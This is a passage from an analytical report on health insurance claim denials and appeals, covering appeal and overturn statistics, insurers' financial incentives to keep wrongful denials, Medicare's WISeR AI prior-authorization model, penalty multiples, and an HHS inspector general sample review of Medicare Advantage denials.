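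Half of surveyed patients with a denied claim said they appealed, while marketplace insurers record appeals against fewer than 1% of denied claims. These figures cover different populations and count different things. The survey counts people, so someone who challenges one of five denials counts as having appealed, whereas insurers count every denied claim, including ones that cost the patient nothing. The survey also covers only denials that people noticed and remembered, which tend to be expensive. More than half of those with a denied claim said the original bill was at least $1,000. Some respondents may have described a phone call as an appeal. The Commonwealth Fund's *New Survey* (2026) also reports low response rates, between 1.5% and 14.4% across its three samples, although the results were weighted to correct for this.

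Users of online platforms face similar obstacles. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed a moderation decision. Some platforms offered no review, while others didn't explain how to appeal or never replied to appeals. The survey is better evidence of these obstacles than of how often people appeal, because it counted users rather than decisions.

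### Whether an appeal seems worth it

A patient who knows how to appeal still has to decide whether to bother. In the simplest model, they appeal if

*pV* > *c*

where *p* is the patient's own estimate of the chance of success, *V* is what a reversal would be worth by the time it arrives, and *c* is the cost in money, time and stress. Shavell's condition has the same form, but it assumes that people judge their chances correctly. In the earlier example of a wrongly refused $2,000 scan, an appeal cost $500 and had an 80% chance of success. A patient who puts that chance at 20% will value the appeal at only $400 and give up, so the insurer never learns of the error.

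Such pessimism may often be misplaced. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, 30% of people who challenged a refusal of prior authorization got the care they wanted and another 25% got an alternative. People who didn't challenge a refusal may have had weaker cases, though, so we can't assume they would have done as well.

The model predicts few appeals over small sums, such as the earlier $100 blood test. A software fault could therefore wrongly charge 100,000 people $50 each, or $5 million in total, and still produce hardly any appeals.

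Its prediction for sick people is less clear, because illness can make care more valuable but also harder to fight for. Delay reduces the value of winning. Nearly 80% of those who had received a decision on a prior authorization appeal told the Commonwealth Fund that they had waited at least two weeks. A patient may also have to win repeatedly. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026), a group that helps patients with appeals, describes an 80-year-old client who was relearning to walk after a hip operation. She had to file more than ten appeals because her insurer kept trying to end coverage of her stay in a nursing facility.

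Frail people do appeal when enough is at stake. *Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now?*, a study of discharge appeals at one nursing facility, found that 47 patients appealed across 453 admissions. Their average age was 79, and 36 lost their final appeal. High stakes can encourage people with weak cases too. *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals* examined second-level appeals from 2020 to 2025 over GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Success rates stayed low throughout, and by 2025 about half of the unfavourable outcomes involved prescriptions for uses that regulators had not approved.

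A poor notice can discourage an appeal by making success look less likely and by adding to the work. Medicare's auditors found faulty denial letters, some of which did not clearly explain the reason for the denial or would have been hard for patients to understand. HHS OIG found that appeal rates under different Medicare Advantage contracts ranged from 0% to 40.5% in 2016. Under 18 of the contracts, insurers issued 2.4 million denials and received 1,838 appeals, about one for every 1,300 denials. OIG suggests that differences in how insurers communicate with patients and providers may partly explain such low rates. Connecticut now requires insurers to advertise a state assistance programme on the front page of every denial, and Pollitz and colleagues report that this increased referrals. A change to a letter can therefore change how many people seek help, even if the quality of the insurer's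 decisions stays the same.

### Administrative burden and sludge

Scholars of public administration call the difficulty of dealing with an organisation's procedures "administrative burden". Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who developed the idea, divide it into the effort of learning the rules, the effort of complying with them and the psychological strain of the experience. "Sludge" is a related term for needless friction that makes it harder for people to get what they want or are owed.

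In Shavell's model, the right burden on appellants improves the appeals system by deterring people whose cases were decided correctly. But in practice, a phone queue deters people with little time, and a complicated form deters people who can't understand it, even if the insurer owes them money. One person in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups paid for a denied lab test because he was busy and worried about his credit record.

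Language can make insurance harder to understand. In KFF's survey, 45% of those who answered in Spanish had difficulty understanding statements about what their insurer would pay, compared with 30% of all respondents. A college degree did not seem to help, as 58% of graduates found at least one aspect of their insurance difficult to understand, compared with 51% of all insured adults.

### When the doctor or hospital appeals

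A doctor or hospital can challenge a denial instead of the patient, and providers may well file most Medicare Advantage appeals. The figures HHS OIG used don't show whether they do, because insurers did not have to report who filed each appeal. But providers had a great deal at stake, since 82% of the denials that insurers overturned between 2014 and 2016 concerned payment to providers for care that patients had already received.

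In many of these cases, the patient has nothing to gain from an appeal. A hospital in the insurer's network usually can't bill the patient if the insurer refuses to pay, so the hospital bears the loss and must decide whether to appeal. Patients have more reason to act when an insurer refuses to approve care before it is given. Such refusals made up about 3% of denials in 2016, but 18% of those overturned over the three years. Patients and doctors may push harder for a reversal when treatment depends on it, although insurers may have made more mistakes in these cases.

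Billing departments can often get a denial reversed without a formal appeal. *Variation in medical claim denials* compared insurers' first and final decisions in a large claims dataset. For professional services, such as doctors' visits, Medicare Advantage insurers initially denied 10.5% of claims but finally denied only 4.1%. They reversed 60.8% of all their initial denials. Appeals can hardly explain this, since people appealed only about 1% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2014–16, according to HHS OIG. Presumably, billing staff corrected and resubmitted many of the claims. There can therefore be many errors, and many corrections, even when few people appeal.

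For Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, insurers initially denied 15.1% of such claims and reversed 51.1% of the denials. That left 7.4% of claims unpaid, almost twice the share for Medicare Advantage. The data do not show how many of those final denials were correct. But if providers treating poorer patients have fewer staff to chase payments, more of the wrongful denials they receive will stand.

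### When AI writes the appeal

Software now makes several of these steps easier. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* describes Claimable, a company founded in 2023 that uses a language model to write appeal letters based on insurance law, legal precedents and medical literature, and sends them to the insurer. Business Report's *Turning the tables* covers similar tools from Sheer Health and Counterforce Health that scan policies, explain jargon and flag coding errors. These tools could help patients recognise a mistake as well as contest it. By November 2026, Semuels was recommending AI to readers of Time magazine in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (2026).

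The national figures do not yet show a surge in appeals. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*, people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims that year, and the rate was still below 1% in 2024. In Medicare Advantage, KFF found an appeal rate of 11.7% in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024. Both series end before the most recent tools could have had much effect.

People appealed about 11% of Medicare Advantage denials in both 2021 and 2023, even though the number of first-level appeals rose by about 60%. MedPAC (2025), which advises Congress on Medicare, counted 230,000 of these appeals in 2021 and 370,000 in 2023. By its figures, denials also rose over the same period, from about 2.1 million to 3.2 million.

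A more recent study of about 51,000 New York cases, reported by Healthcare Dive, found that appeals became more common and the share that succeeded rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025. If easier appeals had mainly attracted people with weak cases, we would expect the success rate to fall. The study did not establish why it rose. Insurers may have made more mistakes, or patients and doctors may have written better appeals. Elsewhere, appeals have become less successful. Marketplace insurers upheld 56% of appealed denials in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals* describes an earlier period in which appeals increased while overturn rates fell.

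If AI eventually raises appeal rates, the records could become much more informative about error rates. Suppose that half of the hypothetical insurer's 2,000 wrongly denied patients appeal, along with 40% of the 8,000 whose denials were correct. The appeal rate rises from 1% to 42%. If reviewers make no mistakes, they reverse 1,000 of the 4,200 appealed denials, so the overturn rate falls from 80% to 24%. If unappealed denials are wrong no more often than appealed ones, then between 10% and 24% of all denials are wrong. With a 1% appeal rate, the same assumption gave a range of 0.8% to 80%.

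The true error rate is 20% throughout. Someone watching only the appeal rate would think the insurer had become far less accurate, while someone watching only the overturn rate would think it had improved. Trends are especially hard to interpret while people are still adopting the tools.

The narrower range also depends on reviewers staying accurate as their workload grows 42-fold. If they rushed and missed half of the wrongful denials, the overturn rate would be 12%, which is far too low to serve as an upper limit on the true error rate of 20%. An insurer might automate its reviews to keep up, and the new software could repeat the original software's mistakes.

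Insurers already object to the cost of the AI billing tools that providers use. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports on insurers' studies of these tools, whose makers blame the billing system instead. In PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva raises the more troubling possibility that insurers could use AI to identify people unlikely to appeal and deny their claims. This is a worst case, not a documented practice. If insurers did this, unappealed denials could be wrong more often than appealed ones, and the overturn rate would no longer be a safe upper limit on the error rate.

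The tools may also help some people much more than others. Early users include younger adults who already ask chatbots for health advice, according to Business Report. Felstiner and colleagues warned in 1980 that making the last stages of a dispute easier could widen inequality, because it helps people who have already recognised an injury and blamed someone for it. Experiments that offer help with appeals to randomly chosen people could test whether AI tools have this effect. Without them, a rise in appeals may mostly reveal errors affecting people who were already likely to complain.

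## When does a deployer gain from wrong decisions?

When a wrongly denied patient gives up, the insurer keeps money it owed. We can estimate how much it gains without knowing whether anyone there intended this.

### The gain from one wrongful denial

Suppose a wrongful denial saves an insurer *B*. With probability *a*, the patient appeals and wins, so the insurer pays *B* after all, plus a handling cost *k*. Earlier, *a* was the share of all denials that people appeal. Here it covers only wrongful denials and counts only successful appeals. The insurer's expected gain is:

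*B* − *a*(*B* + *k*)

If *B* is $10,000, *a* is 10% and *k* is $300, the insurer gains $10,000 − 0.1 × $10,300 = $8,970 per wrongful denial. The gain reaches zero when *a* equals *B*/(*B* + *k*), or about 97%. Below that level, the insurer profits because it repays the patients who win and keeps the money it owes to everyone else.

Handling costs matter more for small claims. If the insurer wrongly refuses a $100 blood test and an appeal still costs it $300 to handle, it breaks even when 25% of the refused patients appeal and win. But few people appeal over $100. If only 1% appeal and win, the insurer keeps $96 of every $100 it should have paid.

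This calculation depends heavily on how many unappealed decisions were wrong. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 17.1% of their denials of such stays in June 2024. If all the denials were wrong, *a* is 17.1%, and the insurer's expected gain is about $13,200 per denial. If only the reversed ones were wrong, *a* is 100%, and the insurer loses $300 on each. The true gain would also be smaller than the formula suggests, because a patient refused a nursing facility may need other care that the insurer covers.

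A deployer can protect its gain from wrong decisions by conceding appeals quickly. Losing at independent review hurts a plan's star rating, Medicare's public measure of quality. KFF suggests that insurers expecting few appeals may prefer to concede before that stage. Such an insurer would have a very high overturn rate and still keep the savings from denials that weren't appealed. KFF offers this only as a possible explanation for the 95% overturn rate on nursing-facility appeals.

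### How large a penalty would have to be

To remove the gain, losing an appeal must cost the insurer more than the original claim. Suppose it costs *m* times *B*, plus handling. The expected gain becomes *B* − *a*(*mB* + *k*), which is zero when:

*m* = 1/*a* − *k*/*B*

With a 10% chance of reversal, *m* is 10 − 0.03, or 9.97. The insurer would have to pay nearly $100,000 whenever a patient successfully challenged a $10,000 denial.

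| Chance that a wrongful denial is reversed (*a*) | Gain if the insurer only repays the claim | Multiple needed to remove the gain (*m*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9,897 | 99.97 |
| 4% | $9,588 | 24.97 |
| 10% | $8,970 | 9.97 |
| 50% | $4,850 | 1.97 |
| 95% | $215 | 1.02 |

In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) apply similar reasoning to court awards. They argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily add punitive damages to compensation if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Total damages should equal the harm divided by the probability of being held liable. By this rule, a company held liable for one in ten of the harms it causes should pay ten times the harm in each of those cases.

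Their formula multiplies the harm to the victim, while *m* multiplies the deployer's saving. The two amounts can be very different. An insurer saves $2,000 by refusing a scan, but a patient whose tumour goes unnoticed loses far more. A penalty based on the saving makes wrongful denials unprofitable, while one based on the harm also gives the insurer a reason to prevent accidental errors whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

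American courts do not generally set damages this way. Polinsky and Shavell note the law's emphasis on how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, which makes an honest but profitable mistake hard to punish. Calandrillo (2012) argues that courts should award punitive damages whenever wrongdoers may escape liability, even if their behaviour was not egregious, and criticises the Supreme Court's rough ceiling of ten times compensation. With punitive damages at that ceiling, the insurer pays 11 times compensation in total (*m* = 11), which is enough only if patients overturn at least 9% of wrongful denials. For the invented insurer, whose patients overturn 4%, punitive damages would need to be about 24 times compensation.

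Many patients cannot seek punitive damages. In many American states, policyholders can sue an insurer for handling a claim in bad faith, but the federal law on employee benefits (ERISA) blocks those lawsuits for most employer health plans. A successful claimant usually recovers the denied benefit and perhaps legal fees, so *m* stays close to 1.

A large penalty would also change the appeal rate if patients received the money. In the earlier example, an appeal cost a patient $500, so a wrongly refused $100 blood test was not worth contesting. With a tenfold award and an 80% chance of success, the appeal would return $800 on average. More people would appeal, so a smaller multiple would suffice. But a patient with a 10% chance of overturning a correct refusal of a $2,000 scan would also find it worth appealing. If the excess went into a public fund instead, it would not encourage either weak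 or strong appeals.

### How honest tuning can make a system harsher

A deployer can end up profiting from errors that nobody intended. Errors against people usually come to light only if those people complain, while the deployer uses fraud and cost controls to look for errors in people's favour.

The invented insurer made 2,000 wrongful denials and 900 wrongful approvals. Successful appeals revealed 80 of the wrongful denials. Suppose its cost-control staff found half of the wrongful approvals, or 450. Its engineers would see more than five wrongful approvals for every wrongful denial, although wrongful denials were more than twice as common. They would then make the software stricter to reduce the errors they know about.

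| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Found through appeals (4%) | 80 | 120 |
| Wrongful approvals | 900 | 600 |
| Found by cost controls (50%) | 450 | 300 |
| All known errors | 530 | 420 |
| All actual errors | 2,900 | 3,600 |

Known errors fall by about a fifth, so the engineers have good reason to think they improved the software, but actual errors rise by almost a quarter. Retraining a model on corrected decisions could have the same effect even if no engineer chose a stricter setting.

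The drift can go the other way, depending on who looks for errors. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, describes an automated system that rated American veterans' disabilities and awarded much higher benefits than human raters would have approved. The veterans had little reason to complain, and staff overrode only 2% of the system's 1.4 million assessments.

### Fixed payments per member

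The incentive to deny also depends on who keeps *B*. Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed amount for each member, however much care the member receives, so the insurer keeps what it does not spend. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) calls the potential incentive to deny care and payment to increase profits a central concern about this model.

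Federal rules require Medicare Advantage insurers to spend at least 85% of their revenue on care and quality improvement, or return the difference to the government. An insurer already at that limit gains little extra profit from further denials. Insurers also have less incentive to deny claims when an employer pays its workers' claims itself and hires an insurer only to administer them, because the employer keeps the saving. But the insurer may still want to show that it controls costs.

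### Medicare's WISeR model

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, introduced a more direct incentive in traditional Medicare in January 2026. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments in six states, and CMS pays them a share of the spending their denials avert. By contrast, CMS pays Medicare's regular contractors for pre-payment reviews based on what the reviews cost, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's watchdog.

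According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), CMS calculates the company's payment by starting with what Medicare typically pays for the treatment in that area. It then subtracts a percentage equal to the share of claims denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, since those savings predate the programme. The company gets 25% of the rest, and a quality score can reduce this by 5% or 10%.

For a $10,000 treatment with a 10% denial rate in 2025, a company with a top quality score would earn $2,250 per denial and nothing per approval. If a denial is later overturned, CMS withholds or takes back the payment, but the guide sets no additional charge. If handling the challenge costs the company $100, wrongful denials remain profitable on average until about 96% of them are reversed.

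The quality adjustment may be too small to change this. Suppose a company correctly denies 200 such requests and earns $450,000. If it also wrongly denied 50 others and its quality score fell from the top band to the bottom, it would earn $2,025 per denial, or $506,250 in total. Even if half of the wrongful denials were reversed, it would still earn $455,625.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* makes the opposite case. A qualified clinician must review every denial, and CMS audits whether decisions follow Medicare's rules. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company pays for each new review but is paid at most once per patient for a given treatment. CMS can also withhold payments or remove a company from the programme. Losing the contract would cost a company far more than a 10% deduction, so these safeguards depend heavily on whether the audits find wrongful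 denials that nobody challenged.

Under the CMS guide, people can formally appeal only the denial of a claim, which a doctor submits only after providing the treatment. If the company refuses advance approval, the doctor can resubmit the request or provide the treatment and risk not being paid. If the doctor and patient give up instead, there is no claim to appeal, and the company keeps its payment.

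Early records show serious problems, but they do not establish how many denials were wrong. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Some of these denials were probably correct, since CMS chose treatments it considers prone to fraud and waste. *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* (PYMNTS) reports that the contractor in Texas approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after physician review.

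Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. CMS threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor. Yet EFF reports that Innovaccer had told CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and that the company would automatically approve every request until it was. Despite the payment formula, Innovaccer planned to forgo its fees when its technology failed.

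Olsen (2026), in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, reports that lawmakers are seeking more information about the programme, including its approvals, denials and appeals. CMS would also need to publish the results of its accuracy audits to show how often the companies are wrong. The programme's future is uncertain because the stopgap law that left it running expires on December 11, 2026.

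### Recovery auditors and penalties

Medicare has for years used a similar arrangement with its recovery auditors, contractors that look for mistakes in claims it has already paid. They keep a percentage of the overpayments they recover, which was roughly 9% to 12.5% for most claims in the programme's early years. An auditor must return its fee if the hospital or doctor wins an appeal. Medicare also pays auditors for finding underpayments, which gives them some reason to look for errors in both directions.

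HHS OIG found that providers appealed about 6% of the overpayments that auditors identified in fiscal years 2010 and 2011, and won about 44% of those appeals. Hospitals tend to cite the share of appeals they win as evidence of careless auditing, while the auditors' defenders divide the reversals by all overpayment findings, which gives 2.6%. Under the assumptions explained earlier, the error rate is between 2.6% and 44%.

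Public agencies can also gain when they keep the penalties they impose. Michigan's unemployment agency charged people accused of fraud a penalty of four times the disputed amount, and Charette reports that the agency's funds grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year. In the model, such a penalty raises *B* from $1,000 to $5,000 for a $1,000 accusation. That income can make an agency reluctant to question its software even if no official profits personally.

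### What wrongful denials cost the deployer

The model so far leaves out several costs, one of which is that patients may leave an insurer that treats them badly. Suppose 20% of those wrongly denied leave, and each would have brought in $2,000 of future profit. The expected loss is $400 per wrongful denial, which outweighs the $96 gain on a blood test but not the $8,970 gain on a $10,000 claim. Competition may therefore protect patients better against small wrongful denials than large ones. It offers less protection to workers whose employer chooses their insurer, and none to people claiming public benefits from the only agency that pays them.

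Delayed care can also become more expensive. If one in ten wrongly denied patients later needs a $50,000 hospital stay, the expected cost is $5,000 per wrong denial, more than half of the gain. But the patient may have changed insurers by then, and a company that covers only prescription drugs doesn't pay for hospital stays.

Regulators can penalize deployers even when nobody appeals. CMS audits a sample of Medicare Advantage insurers each year and can fine them for serious violations, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. If the fine averages $20,000 per wrongful denial caught and audits catch 5% of wrongful denials, the expected fine is $1,000 per wrongful denial. In the main example, the insurer would still gain $7,970. The regulator would have to catch about nine times as many wrongful denials, or impose much larger fines, to eliminate that gain.

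### Savings from correct denials

Insurers also save money by refusing care that patients don't need. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that spending per person on skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat wounds, ranged from $143 in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma. That difference is large enough to make waste plausible, though some of it may reflect patients' needs. A reviewer who refused only unnecessary treatments could save Medicare a great deal of money without wrongly denying any care.

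The best-known estimate of what prior authorization saves comes from *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot-Goldberg, Burn, Layton and colleagues, 2023), which studied low-income Medicare patients whom the government had randomly assigned to default drug plans. Some plans required prior authorization for a drug that others covered without it. Because the assignment was random, differences in drug use probably came from the plans' rules rather than the patients' health.

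Prior authorization reduced use of the restricted drugs by 26.8%. About half of the affected patients took a related drug instead, and the rest took neither drug. The restrictions cut drug spending by $96 per person per year, or 3.6%, while adding about $10 in paperwork costs. Insurers can therefore save much more than the rules cost to administer.

The study does not show how much of the saving came from wrongful denials. Some doctors may have avoided the restricted drug without submitting a request, so no denial would appear in the records. The paper estimates that the savings probably exceeded what patients would have paid for the drugs they went without. That is weak evidence that the patients didn't need the drugs, because people on low incomes can't pay much even for drugs that help them a lot.

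### Incentives and motives

Published contracts and payment formulas show that some deployers can profit from wrongful denials, but not that they issue such denials deliberately. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuits allege that the insurers do, and the insurers deny wrongdoing.

Denial rates offer some support for the suspicion. KFF reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals, where the average stay cost traditional Medicare $43,000, and 54% for inpatient rehabilitation, where it cost $24,000. They denied less than 8% of requests overall. Insurers exploiting patients would produce this pattern, since the gain from a wrongful denial grows with *B*, but so would insurers trying to prevent waste, since unnecessary expensive care wastes the most money. Appeals succeeded 36% of the time for long-term care hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation,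 compared with 95% for skilled nursing facilities, where insurers denied only 12% of requests.

The high overall approval rate is evidence against the simplest form of the accusation, that the insurer tries to collect $8,970 as often as possible. Such an insurer would refuse far more than 8% of requests. But an insurer might refuse fewer to avoid attracting regulators' attention or provoking more appeals, so a high approval rate does not rule out selective exploitation.

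The known causes of wrongful denials also include both mistakes and choices. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that most of the wrongful payment denials in its sample came from human error, such as overlooking a document, or from systems that were not programmed or updated correctly. Some wrongful refusals of prior authorization happened because insurers applied their own clinical criteria that went beyond Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Those criteria were a choice, although Medicare's guidance did not make clear whether insurers could use them.

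Evidence of what a deployer knew would be more informative than its profits. Managers might have learned of a high error rate from internal tests and kept the software unchanged because few people appealed. An insurer could also have used predictions of who would appeal when deciding which claims to deny, as Oliva fears. Randomly varying how easy it is to appeal could help test for this. If an insurer denied more claims from patients who faced a harder appeals process than from other patients with similar claims, that would be strong evidence that it was considering how likely patients were to appeal.

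## What has been found in health insurance?

Medicare Advantage insurers have for years reversed most of the denials that people appeal, according to regulators' figures. A rarer kind of evidence comes from a 2022 study by the health department's inspector general, in which outside experts checked a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone had appealed them. The experts found that most of the denials were right.

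### How an appeal moves through Medicare Advantage

When a doctor requests prior authorization, the insurer's clinical staff, sometimes using software, check the request against the coverage rules and approve all, part or none of it. KFF reports that 99% of Medicare Advantage members belong to plans that require prior authorization for some services, usually expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Insurers can also refuse a claim for payment after the patient has received the care. Under the contracts that HHS OIG examined for 2016, insurers issued about 36 million of these payment denials, compared with 1 million authorization denials.

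A patient whose insurer refuses authorization can go without the treatment, pay for it or appeal. The insurer usually hears the first appeal, although independent organisations hear it for certain services. If the insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an outside contractor called the Independent Review Entity. A patient who loses there can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the Medicare Appeals Council. Doctors and hospitals in the insurer's network dispute unpaid claims with the insurer under their contracts, and cannot take those disputes to the independent reviewers.

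In a Marketplace plan, a patient who loses the first appeal has to request an external review, and very few do. In Medicare Advantage, an appeal that the insurer rejects goes to independent review automatically, so the insurer can't count on the patient giving up after the first loss. Losing at independent review also hurts the plan's star rating, which affects the insurer's bonus payments from Medicare.

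Insurers may therefore concede early to avoid a loss, as KFF suggested. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review also makes insurers consider the first appeal more carefully. Either response would raise the overturn rate without changing how many mistakes insurers initially made.

### The appeal record to 2024

Patients and providers filed more than 863,000 first-level appeals between 2014 and 2016, according to HHS OIG. They won about 649,000 in whole or in part, which gives the 75% overturn rate that critics of the industry often cite. Those appeals covered only 1% of denials.

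That 1% mostly reflects payment denials, which far outnumbered authorization denials. KFF's later figures cover only authorization denials, of which people appealed 7.5% in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024. Much of the gap between 1% and 11.5% comes from what each source counts, so it doesn't show that appeals became ten times as common.

In 2024, insurers decided 52.8 million authorization requests and denied 7.7% of them. About a quarter of these denials were partial. For example, an insurer might approve 10 therapy sessions when the doctor had asked for 14.

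Comparisons between insurers depend heavily on whether denials are counted per request or per member. KFF found that UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests in 2024, about three times Elevance's 4.2%. Both companies issued about 13 denials per 100 members, because Elevance handled three requests per member and UnitedHealth only one. Centene had both many requests per member and a high denial rate, so it issued about 36 denials per 100 members. It reversed 95.5% of the denials that people appealed.

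Each year, auditors for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) examine a sample of denials to see whether they were appropriate. In 2015, CMS cited 56% of the contracts it audited for inappropriate denials. This is a share of contracts, so a contract with one inappropriate denial in the sample could count the same as a contract with dozens. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, CMS does not calculate a rate of inappropriate denials from these samples.

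### The 2024 disclosure rule

A 2024 CMS rule requires insurers in several public programmes to post prior authorization statistics on their websites every year. The first figures, for 2025, were due by the end of March 2026. KFF collected them from 14 large insurers.

| Market | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials overturned | Automatic independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | Yes |
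| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | No |
| Affordable Care Act Marketplace | 18% | 43% | No |

The 67% for Medicare Advantage is lower than the 80.7% in KFF's 2024 figures, but this doesn't show that insurers became less willing to reverse denials. The 67% figure covers only the largest insurers and excludes urgent requests. KFF also weighted it by each insurer's membership, because the insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received. An insurer with a handful of appeals therefore counts as much as one with thousands if both have the same number of members.

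Without the missing counts, readers also can't calculate an appeal rate from the required figures, so they can't work out even the lowest possible error rate. If people won 67% of their appeals, the published percentage would be the same whether they appealed 1% of denials or 20%, but insurers would have reversed 0.67% of all denials in the first case and 13.4% in the second. An insurer that reports approving 0% of requests on appeal may have rejected every appeal or received none.

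The rule has other gaps. Insurers don't have to separate their results by type of treatment or explain why they reversed a denial. The rule also exempts prescription drugs and the plans that private employers fund themselves, which cover most workers who get insurance through their job. KFF could not find the figures for CVS's Marketplace plans.

CMS has started to address the missing counts. Its July 2026 template describes numerators and denominators as "expected", though insurers may still omit them. A rule it proposed in 2026 would require the counts and add the number of requests that remain denied after appeal. For Medicare Advantage, the administration plans to require figures for each type of service from 2027, but KFF expects to wait several years for the data.

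In the table, the overturn rate is highest in the only market with automatic review, which fits the theory that such review encourages reversals. Centene's results also fit, since it reversed more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage and 54% in the Marketplace. But UnitedHealth reversed 81% in Medicaid, which does not fit, because upheld denials there do not go automatically to an outside reviewer. Patients, treatments and company policies also differ between markets, so automatic review is probably only part of the explanation.

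### What reviewers found in 430 files

For its 2022 study, the HHS Office of Inspector General looked for errors in a sample of denials instead of relying on appeals. It obtained lists of every denial that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, 282,830 in total. These insurers covered nearly 80% of Medicare Advantage members. The investigators grouped the denials by type and by how many the insurer had issued, then randomly selected 250 authorization denials and 250 payment denials.

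The investigators removed 70 cases that were not genuine refusals of Medicare-covered care, such as duplicate claims and cases about extras like gym membership. That left 247 authorization denials and 183 payment denials. They had sampled proportionally fewer cases from the insurers with the most denials to limit the paperwork, so they weighted the results to represent the full lists.

Specialists in Medicare's coverage and billing rules examined every file. In 268 cases, the only questions were administrative, such as whether a provider had filed a claim on time. The other 162 also needed a physician to judge whether the care was medically necessary. If the physician thought it was not, the investigators counted the denial as correct. If the physician thought it was necessary, or wanted a second opinion, a panel of three physicians discussed the case. The investigators counted the denial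 as an error only if the panel agreed that the patient needed the care and a coverage specialist confirmed that the request met Medicare's rules.

Finding an insurer at fault required three physicians, while one was enough to clear it, so the estimates are probably conservative for denials that depended on medical judgement.

| Finding | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization denials where the request met Medicare's rules | 13.3% | 8.9–19.3% |
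| Authorization denials where the request met the rules and the insurer reversed itself within three months | 2.8% | 1.4–5.7% |
| Payment denials where the claim met Medicare's and the insurer's rules | 18.1% | 11.7–26.8% |
| Payment denials where the claim met the rules and the insurer reversed itself within three months | 6.3% | 3.0–12.9% |

The confidence intervals, which reflect the uncertainty from sampling, are wide, but even their lower ends imply many errors. The central estimates are that the 15 insurers wrongly refused 1,631 authorization requests in that week and reversed 343 of those refusals within three months, leaving almost four in five in place.

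Insurers reversed every wrongful authorization denial in the sample that someone appealed. There were few such cases, but the reversals suggest that the main obstacle was getting an appeal filed, rather than getting the reviewer to see the mistake.

Some of the refusals involved very little money. One insurer would not pay for a $112 walker for a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such limit, and the physicians concluded that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. In another case, a patient with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a scan to assess how far the disease had spread. The insurer approved the scan on appeal, but the physicians thought the original request had contained enough evidence.

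Several insurers discovered their own mistakes while preparing files for the study's investigators and reversed the denials. The investigators left these reversals out of the 2.8% and 6.3% because they could not know whether the insurers would otherwise have noticed the mistakes.

### Human errors and software errors

Many of the wrongful payment denials were human mistakes. One insurer refused to pay for a cancer patient's radiation treatment because its reviewer did not see that the insurer had already authorized it. Automated systems replace people who also make mistakes, so a deployer can fairly ask critics to compare its software with the record of human reviewers instead of with perfection.

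A single software fault can cause the same error in many claims. One insurer's system selected the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, so the provider appeared to be out of network. The insurer noticed the error only when the investigators asked for the file. It then paid the $108 claim and reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

The study measured the combined output of staff and software in one week of 2019, before the latest tools existed. It did not estimate separate error rates for automated and manual decisions, so the 13% figure is not an error rate for artificial intelligence. An insurer that has since automated more of its reviews could now have a higher or lower rate.

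The estimate also depends on the reference standard, which was traditional Medicare's coverage rules. Some refusals based on insurers' own clinical criteria may have been correct by CMS's looser standard at the time, which allowed such criteria if they were based on evidence and did not contradict Medicare's. According to KFF, since 2024 CMS has barred insurers from using prior authorization to make coverage more restrictive than in traditional Medicare. Insurers would find the same refusals harder to defend today.

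### How 13% and 75% can both be correct

Insurers reversed 75% of the denials that were appealed. This is consistent with only 13% of denials being wrong, because the 13% is a share of all authorization denials, whether or not they were appealed.

At 2019 appeal and overturn rates, people would have appealed 75 of every 1,000 authorization denials, and insurers would have reversed about 60 of them. By the inspector general's estimate, 133 of the 1,000 denied requests had met Medicare's rules. The same set of decisions therefore has an overturn rate of 80% and an error rate of 13%.

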